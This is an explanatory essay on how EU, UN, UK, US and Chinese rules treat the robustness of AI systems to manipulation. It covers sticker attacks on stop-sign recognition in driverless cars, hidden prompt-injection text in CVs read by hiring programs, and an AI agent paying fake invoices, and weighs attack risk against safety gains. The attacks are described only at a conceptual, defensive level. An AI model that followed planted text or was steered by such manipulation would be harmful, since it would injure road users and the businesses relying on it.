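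### General-purpose models, the United States and China

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models. Article 55 covers those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks they find, and protect the models and the computers that hold them. The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

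According to *Regulating AI Agents*, when a company builds a model into a high-risk system, the emphasis of the security duties shifts from protecting the model itself to resisting manipulation. The developer of a language model could therefore meet its duties by guarding the model against theft, while a company that turns the model into a hiring program would have to make the program resist manipulation by hidden text in CVs.

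The United States has no general federal law like Article 15. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased models. It sets no limit on successful prompt injections. For vehicles, the federal road safety agency NHTSA relies on voluntary guidance. Its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises makers to consider sensor manipulation, such as modified road signs.

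China has come closer to setting a numerical requirement. Under its standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, a generative AI service should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard is formally voluntary, but it supports the security assessments that China requires for many public AI services. The test uses a prepared list of questions, so it doesn't measure how well a service holds up when someone keeps rewording a request.

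China also has a compulsory cybersecurity standard for vehicles, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new models since January 2026. It includes technical tests of communication links, software updates and stored data.

### Security rules for carmakers

A car's sign reader can cause a fatal crash, but Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to it directly. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval system, under which an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The Act only requires the Commission to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when writing future approval rules for AI that performs a safety function. Until the Commission does so, carmakers only have to meet the vehicle rules.

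The main security rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), whose original version dates from 2021. It applies to makers of vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, and the EU has required all new cars to comply since July 2024. A carmaker needs approval for the way it manages security and for each type of vehicle.

To get the company approved, the carmaker must show that it has a cyber security management system, a set of procedures to identify risks, test vehicles, watch for attacks and respond to them. They must cover a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The carmaker must report to the authority at least once a year, including on new attacks, and the authority can withdraw the certificate if the response is inadequate.

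For each vehicle type, the carmaker must do an "exhaustive" risk assessment, take proportionate measures and test whether they work. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, focusing on risks rated high in the assessment. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, audits the company on site, uses a matrix to check each requirement and then assesses and tests the vehicle.

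The regulation sets no maximum attack success rate and requires only "appropriate and sufficient testing". National authorities must explain to each other, through a secure database, what minimum performance levels they adopted for the requirements. They may therefore use numerical limits that buyers never see.

Many carmakers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security vendor VicOne, recommends building the management system on this standard and analysing the threats to each vehicle type. The analysis combines the harm an attack could do with how feasible the attack is, given factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it requires.

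Designing a sticker that fools a particular sign-recognition system may take an expert weeks, so an analyst might rate the attack as difficult. That rating can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a working pattern, because anyone with a printer can then use it.

### Whether an altered sign counts as a cyber attack

Regulation 155 lists many threats that every risk assessment must consider, but road signs are not among them. The table shows the closest entries.

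| Entry | Example in the regulation | Why an altered sign may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, false messages | A faked satellite navigation signal or message from another vehicle | A sign is not an electronic message |
| 6.1, untrusted sources | Information from an unreliable source | The entry concerns communication channels, and the prescribed remedy is to verify that a message is authentic, which a painted sign does not allow |
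| 16.3, interference with sensors | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | The camera records the sign correctly |
| 32.1, manipulated sensor information | A magnet that misleads a sensor on the gearbox | The attacker alters something outside the car |

Carmakers can argue that the regulation doesn't cover stickers, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and a sticker leaves every component in the car intact. An infrared projector or a device that creates false lidar readings fits the list better, since it sends a signal into a sensor.

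The argument for including stickers is stronger. A sign reader is electronic, and the regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit. The magnet example shows that an attacker doesn't have to break into any software. Carmakers must also consider any other relevant risk, even if the list doesn't name it. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats altered signs as a matter for cybersecurity risk assessment.

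Hamon and Junklewitz also explain why a carmaker would find the risk hard to quantify. An analyst must check whether a published attack can be reproduced and works under real conditions, but researchers' code is often unsuitable for this. It was also still unclear how to measure a model's resistance to attack. The rooftop tests support this account, because the researchers had to rebuild the sticker attacks themselves and found that most failed on real cars.

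A carmaker might overlook stickers in good faith because the list does not mention them. The authority might then never test for them, since it concentrates on the risks that the carmaker rated high. The United Kingdom proposed changes to the list in April 2026. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) mentions false messages, malicious code and unauthorised access, but not altered signs.

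### Safety rules for automated driving

Safety law also covers the altered sign, because a sign reader that misses a stop sign is dangerous whatever the cause. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a predefined route or as self-parking cars. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many self-parking vehicles a maker can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026).

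The regulation requires "operational safety", which means no unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without any fault in the system. Its examples include false or missed detection of objects. A sticker that hides a stop sign causes a missed detection, so the maker can't dismiss the problem by saying that every part worked as designed.

Risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher overall than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The technical annex suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible benchmark, but lets manufacturers use other methods. Such a benchmark limits average harm but not the share of attacks that succeed.

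For a fleet of 10,000 driverless taxis that each operate for 5,000 hours a year, the benchmark allows five deaths a year. If ordinary crashes kill three people in a year and a vandal with stickers kills one, the fleet still meets the benchmark, even if the stickers work every time. An estimate made before the taxis enter service may omit attacks entirely.

The result could change if a regulator assessed each situation separately. Nearly every human driver would see a stop sign with stickers on it, so a machine that always missed it would be worse in that situation. The definition refers to both the "overall level of risk" and comparable "situations", so it could support either approach.

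New UN rules take a similar approach. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

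UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm, describes the performance requirements in the draft rules as qualitative. Makers must also monitor their vehicles in service, report safety problems and update their list of hazards with what they learn. This would give them a reason to add an attack to the list once it had happened.

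The rules exist both as a technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws and as a draft UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, under which countries would recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, it becomes law after six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

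Carmakers can also follow ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, published in December 2024. It builds on older standards for faulty components and for functions that work as designed but not well enough. Carmakers that follow it have to argue, with evidence, that the AI's errors do not create unreasonable risk. Like the UN rules, the specification sets no universal limit on successful attacks.

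### The British standard of a careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest example of a human benchmark. It requires the government to publish safety principles intended to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the average across all drivers, which includes crashes by drunk or distracted drivers. The government plans to put the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

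If drivers who are not careful and competent cover 10% of the miles and are involved in 40% of human crashes, the other drivers have 60% of the crashes on 90% of the miles. Their crash rate is two-thirds of the overall rate, so a machine would have to crash a third less often than the average driver to match them. This stricter benchmark lowers the permitted average crash rate but does not require testing the machine under attack.

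If regulators applied the benchmark to a single event, however, it would distinguish between attacks. A careful driver new to the area might also drive past a stop sign that somebody had knocked down but would notice one with a small sticker on it, so the machine would have an excuse only in the first case. Regulators would then demand extra protection only against attacks that fool machines and not people. An average across all journeys seems the more natural reading, because the Act's wording concerns the level of safety that vehicles achieve.

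### One altered sign under EU rules

Suppose a driverless shuttle serves a fixed route in an EU city. Somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign, the shuttle's sign-recognition system misses the sign, and the shuttle hits a cyclist.

Before the shuttle went into service, its maker had to assess security risks under Regulation 155. If the assessment covered altered signs, the maker had to take proportionate measures against them. For manipulated sensor data, the regulation suggests comparing several sources of information. One source could be a map of the route, which would show that a stop sign belongs at this junction. This defence is practical because EU law limits approval to predefined routes and areas. If the assessment left out altered signs, the authority could have refused approval, but only if it noticed.

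The maker also had to show under Regulation 2022/1426 that missed detections do not create unreasonable risk. The crash alone does not prove that the maker failed to meet this requirement, because the shuttle may still be safer overall than a human-driven one. After the crash, the maker has to include the attack in its security reporting and supply data on the shuttle's safety in service. The authority can demand improvements and, in serious cases, withdraw approval.

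Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly, and EU product liability law matters more for the cyclist. If the shuttle was defective, the maker cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a third party helped cause the harm. A national court would have to decide whether a sign reader that one sticker can fool is defective. The person who put up the sticker could be prosecuted under national law, as Kelly Hallett was in Utah.

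The result is different for a car with a driver. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In the text on EUR-Lex, these systems "support – but do not replace – a driver". The law treats the driver as the safeguard against a missed sign, although drivers may stop paying attention when a system usually works. In the EU, the regulation's technical requirements apply only if the maker chooses to fit such a system.

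### Process, attack rate or average error rate

Regulators could require makers to follow a process, keep the attack success rate below a limit, or achieve a lower average error rate. The main European, UN and British rules mostly combine a required process with a general comparison to human drivers.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must show | Numerical limit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
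| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy and protection | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Documented adversarial testing | None on attacks | In force |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle makers | Management system, risk assessment and tests | None | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Makers of fully automated vehicles | No more overall risk than manual driving | Suggested death rate, not an attack rate | In force |
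| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Makers of automated vehicles | Safety case and management system | None on attacks | Awaiting adoption |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Companies responsible for self-driving vehicles | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | None in the Act | Not fully in operation |

A process requirement obliges the maker to respond to new attacks, whereas a fixed limit on attack success might cover only the kinds that regulators knew about when they wrote it. But two carmakers can follow the same process and sell sign readers that differ greatly in how easily a sticker fools them. Both pass, so a buyer can't tell from the certificates which one is harder to fool.

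Human drivers face nothing comparable to Regulation 155. A learner takes a test in ordinary traffic, and the examiner does not tamper with stop signs to see whether the learner still recognises them. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver took reasonable care. The AI Act's technical duties do not apply to human assessors either. A company whose staff read every CV has no obligation under Article 15 to find out how easily an invented degree would deceive them, while the provider of a program that does the same job will have to protect it against manipulation.

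## Whether exploitability justifies a stricter standard

EU law will require hiring programs to resist manipulation but sets no similar requirement for the recruiters they replace. Whether this difference makes sense depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the stricter standard. On the road, such a standard may lead to more deaths if it keeps self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers off the market, because people will then do more of the driving.

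### The case for one standard

One view is that a death is equally bad whether a tired driver, a software fault or a vandal with a sticker caused it. On this view, regulators should add up the harm they expect from human drivers and from machine drivers, including harm from attacks, and choose the kind with the lower total.

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a report from the policy institute RAND, estimates how many lives could be lost by holding back self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, saving an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators allow only nearly perfect cars, which go on sale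 in 2040 and save an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers examined.

Those two futures differ by 520,000 lives, or about 10,400 a year over 50 years. To justify the delay, attacks would have to kill that many more people under early release than under late release. The delay would also have to make the cars harder to attack, but RAND lists cybersecurity as a separate issue from safety.

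Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, so the figures are useful only for comparing policies. Kalra thought the right answer probably lay between the two, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry. Her husband was president of a self-driving start-up at the time, though RAND says neither he nor his companies influenced the work.

The same reasoning eventually restricts people as well. Once driverless cars put cyclists and pedestrians at less risk than human drivers do, anyone who still drives imposes an avoidable risk on others. If that kind of risk is a good reason to ban drunk driving, it is also a reason to ban human driving. But the case for a ban has to include the risk of attacks on driverless cars. If an attack stopped all of them at once, few people might still be able to drive an ambulance.

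### The latest driverless record

The best evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows how many vehicles were in crashes of each kind per million miles.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
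|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo calculated the human rates from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. It could not adjust for the time of day, and the five areas get little snow.

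Critics dispute what the comparison shows. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that human drivers include inattentive people and people in old cars, so the figures may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that such summaries can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures.

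Waymo has also driven too few miles for fatal crashes to be analysed separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out. At roughly the national death rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving, so one or two more or fewer deaths would greatly change the result.

A smaller independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the main finding. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Their overall crash rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The institute's president, David Harkey,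 said the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

Any attacks during these miles are already in Waymo's totals, but the company sorts crashes by type, such as junction or rear-end, not by whether someone caused them deliberately. If people often made the cars brake for false signs, other drivers should rear-end them more often. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the institute's announcement, found that this happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often than to human drivers. This indirectly suggests that such attacks were rare or unsuccessful up to 2024, but it is little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

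### How many attacks would cancel the gain

RAND reports more than 37,000 deaths on US roads in 2016. Suppose the toll is roughly 40,000 a year and driverless cars drive a tenth of all miles, on which human drivers would have killed 4,000 people. If the cars halve that number, they save 2,000 lives a year, and attacks would have to kill more than 2,000 people annually to outweigh the gain.

In the earlier stop-sign example, one sticker caused about three crashes for every 1,000 driverless cars that passed it. If one in 20 of these crashes killed somebody, 2,000 deaths would require 40,000 crashes. Vandals would need more than 13,000 stickers, each of which stayed up while 1,000 vulnerable cars drove past. Police and carmakers would almost certainly notice the pattern long before there were that many crashes.

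Attackers could cancel a small fleet's safety gain more easily than a large fleet's. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. A group could conceivably cause that many, although nothing in the record suggests that anyone tried.

A regulator worried about attacks could demand a lower average error rate as a safety margin. The next table shows how large that margin would be in the example.

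| Ordinary safety of the driverless cars | Ordinary deaths a year | Deaths from attacks that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% safer than human drivers | 3,600 | 400 |
| Twice as safe | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 times as safe | 400 | 3,600 |
| 100 times as safe | 40 | 3,960 |

The margin grows quickly at first. Making the cars twice as safe instead of 10% safer leaves room for 1,600 more deaths from attacks. Making them 100 times as safe instead of 10 times as safe leaves room for only 360 more, and it doesn't make them any harder to fool with a sticker.

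People often demand a large safety margin for reasons that don't involve an attacker. In the discussion *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Koopman said he had once held that autonomous vehicles needed to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. He expected the public to see each person a machine killed but not the people it saved, and he expected real roads to be harder than the tests. Both are good reasons for caution.

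William Widen, a law professor in the same discussion, objected to companies releasing cars that are less safe than human drivers in the hope of improving them later. He compared this to using people on the road as guinea pigs. His objection doesn't apply to RAND's early cars, which are already 10% safer than human drivers when they go on sale. But that advantage is small enough that, in the example, attacks killing 400 people a year would eliminate it.

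### What a total can leave out

A death total does not show who dies. About one American in 10,000 dies on the road each year. Suppose attackers target a group of 10,000 people, such as the members of a protest movement, and kill five of them a year by interfering with their cars. Those killings alone would give the group about five times the average risk of dying on the road, even if the cars save 2,000 lives across the country. A regulator could reasonably refuse to put one group at greater risk to make everyone else safer. However, only extra deaths count against the machine, because a killer who attacks a car instead of using a gun does not add to the number of murders.

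The timing of the harm matters too. In the example, the cars save five or six lives a day, or about 2,000 a year. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, it would take about 6.4 million cars to do a tenth of all US driving. An attacker might find a way to mislead all of them at once, perhaps through map data that they all download. If one car in 3,200 then had a crash that killed one person, the attack would kill about 2,000 people in an afternoon, as many as the cars save in a year.

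An estimate of expected harm can include such a disaster. A 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 20,000 people adds 200 expected deaths a year, which offsets a tenth of the gain. A 10% chance cancels all of it. Nobody has records that could distinguish these two probabilities, so the result rests on a guess. Many people would also consider 20,000 deaths in a day worse than 20,000 over decades, since hospitals could not cope and the survivors would stop trusting the roads.

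Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* argues that people should not stop worrying about a machine just because it is safer on average. It argues that nobody dismisses a plane crash because planes are still safer than cars, and that people are right to worry about complex, centralised systems they have no choice but to trust. The comparison shows that people accept different standards for different technologies, but not that they should. If stricter rules for planes made flying so expensive that travellers drove instead, more of them would die. The essay concedes that people worry too little about cars.

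Some people may also think that a deliberate killing is worse than an accidental death. If it counts ten times as much, 200 killings a year would cancel the gain instead of 2,000. One reason to give it more weight is that a credible threat to kill gives the attacker power over people who are never hurt. But the same weight has to apply to killings by human drivers, some of whom hit people on purpose. If a driverless car won't do this, the murders it prevents should count in its favor.

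### A limit on errors under attack

A limit on successful attacks addresses the sticker directly, and can completely deter attackers who want money if it makes their attempts unprofitable. It would also reduce the risk that one spectacular attack turns the public against a safer machine. If regulators responded to an attack by banning the cars in the example for five years, an extra 10,000 people would die, far more than most attacks could kill.

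Hardening a sign reader to meet the limit can make it worse in fog or unusual light. If hardening raises ordinary deaths in the example from 2,000 to 2,100 a year, it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 100 deaths a year from attacks. Another 2,000 people die for each year that a maker delays release to meet the limit. As long as attacks on road signs remain rare, a regulator should therefore prefer defences that have little effect on ordinary driving, such as checking signs against a map.

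Testing for attacks can also reveal faults that hurt people when nobody is attacking. Koopman's team found that a widely used vision system failed to detect people in yellow high-visibility clothing, even when they took up much of the picture. A malicious person could exploit this fault, but it would endanger road workers even if nobody did.

The balance is different where attacks are routine. Suppose a bank receives a million account applications each year, and 2% come from impostors. Turning away an honest customer costs the bank $20, and opening an account for an impostor costs $2,000.

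| Who checks identities | Honest customers refused | Impostors accepted | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3% | 10% | $4.6 million |
| Machine | 0.5% | 20% | $8.1 million |
| Machine that makes no ordinary errors | 0% | 20% | $8.0 million |
| Machine that is half as easy to fool | 0.5% | 10% | $4.1 million |

The original machine refuses far fewer honest customers than the staff, yet costs the bank $3.5 million more. Perfect accuracy on honest customers would save only about $100,000. The machine would cost less than the staff if it accepted fewer than 11.2% of impostors, so the bank should set that limit. If impostors made up less than about 0.25% of applicants, the bank could use the original machine without a limit.

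The bank reaches this limit by adding up the same costs for staff and machine, including those caused by impostors. It doesn't have to hold the machine to a higher standard of total harm. A regulator who applies one standard to both can therefore set a separate limit for the machine if the figures support it.

### Restrictions on use

If nobody can make a system hard enough to fool, restricting its use can still keep it away from the decisions that attackers want to influence. Waymo already restricts its cars to urban roads that it has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). An accurate map removes most of the danger of a hidden stop sign.

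People outside the permitted area lose the benefit. If a rule kept the cars in the example off a fifth of their miles, and those miles were as dangerous as the rest, 400 of the 2,000 lives saved each year would be lost. The rule would save lives overall only if attacks on those roads would otherwise have killed more than 400 people a year. A rule that covered only the few junctions where attacks are most dangerous would lose far fewer lives.

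Restricting office software is often cheap. Suppose a company's AI agent handles 10,000 invoices a year. Ten of them are fakes for $50,000 each, and the agent pays one fake in five, so the company can expect to lose $100,000 a year. If an employee who earns $50 an hour spends ten minutes checking each of the 500 largest invoices, including all the fakes, the checks cost about $4,200 a year. They pay for themselves if the employee stops one in 24 of the fakes that the agent would have paid.

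Designers can remove some weaknesses by leaving out a feature. Koopman considered a proposal for cars to use information from people's phones to decide whom to protect in a crash, and predicted that it would instantly create a market for fake data. A car that treats everyone equally gives nobody a reason to buy a false identity, and most people wouldn't want the omitted feature anyway.

### Attackers who turn to people instead

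Making a machine harder to fool, or removing it, may lead attackers to target humans instead. Suppose all 20,000 of the bank's impostors apply through its app, which accepts 20% of them, and the bank improves the app until it accepts only 5%. The bank expects false accounts to fall from 4,000 to 1,000. But the impostors can also apply at a branch, where the staff accept 10%. If they all go there, 2,000 get accounts. The improvement has then prevented 2,000 false accounts, which is still a good result but only two-thirds of the 3,000 the bank expected.

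Attackers who switch methods when one is blocked usually turn to one they had liked less, so the harm from their attacks tends to fall. It can rise if the new method is more violent. A thief who can no longer unlock a phone with a photograph might threaten its owner. A vandal who can no longer fool self-driving cars by putting stickers on a road sign might knock the sign down, which endangers human drivers too.

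A limit for the app alone would therefore overstate how well the bank is protected. The bank should measure how many impostors get an account by any route, including through staff who handle applications the app flags as suspicious. If those staff are easier to fool than the app, a clever impostor will try to get flagged so that staff handle the application.

### Fear of hacking and convenient standards

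People might demand very safe machines for reasons other than a sensible fear of attack. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) consider psychological mechanisms behind extreme safety demands for self-driving cars, including algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on a program's decisions) and illusory superiority (people's tendency to think they are better than average). A driver who believes she is twice as safe as the average person will regard a car that is 40% safer than average as a step down, even if nobody could hack it.

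It is unclear how much fear of hacking adds to these demands. A survey could test this by telling half the participants, chosen at random, that attacks on the car always fail, and then asking everyone how safe the car must be before they would ride in it. If both groups gave the same answer, fear of hacking would explain little of the demand. Asking people whether they worry about hacking would not be enough, because someone can worry about it and still demand the same crash rate as everyone else.

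Exploitability can also serve as a pretext. No search for attacks is complete, so an opponent of driverless cars can always name one that the maker hasn't tested. Infobae reports that some large American cities are reluctant to admit Waymo because they fear traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs. Voters can debate those reasons openly. If a city instead cited the risk of stickers that fool the cars, it could keep raising its demands without having to defend its view on jobs.

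A city that is really worried about attacks should be able to say which attack it fears, how often it would tolerate that attack succeeding, and what test would satisfy it. If someone has removed a stop sign, the city should excuse a machine for failing to stop just as it would excuse a person.
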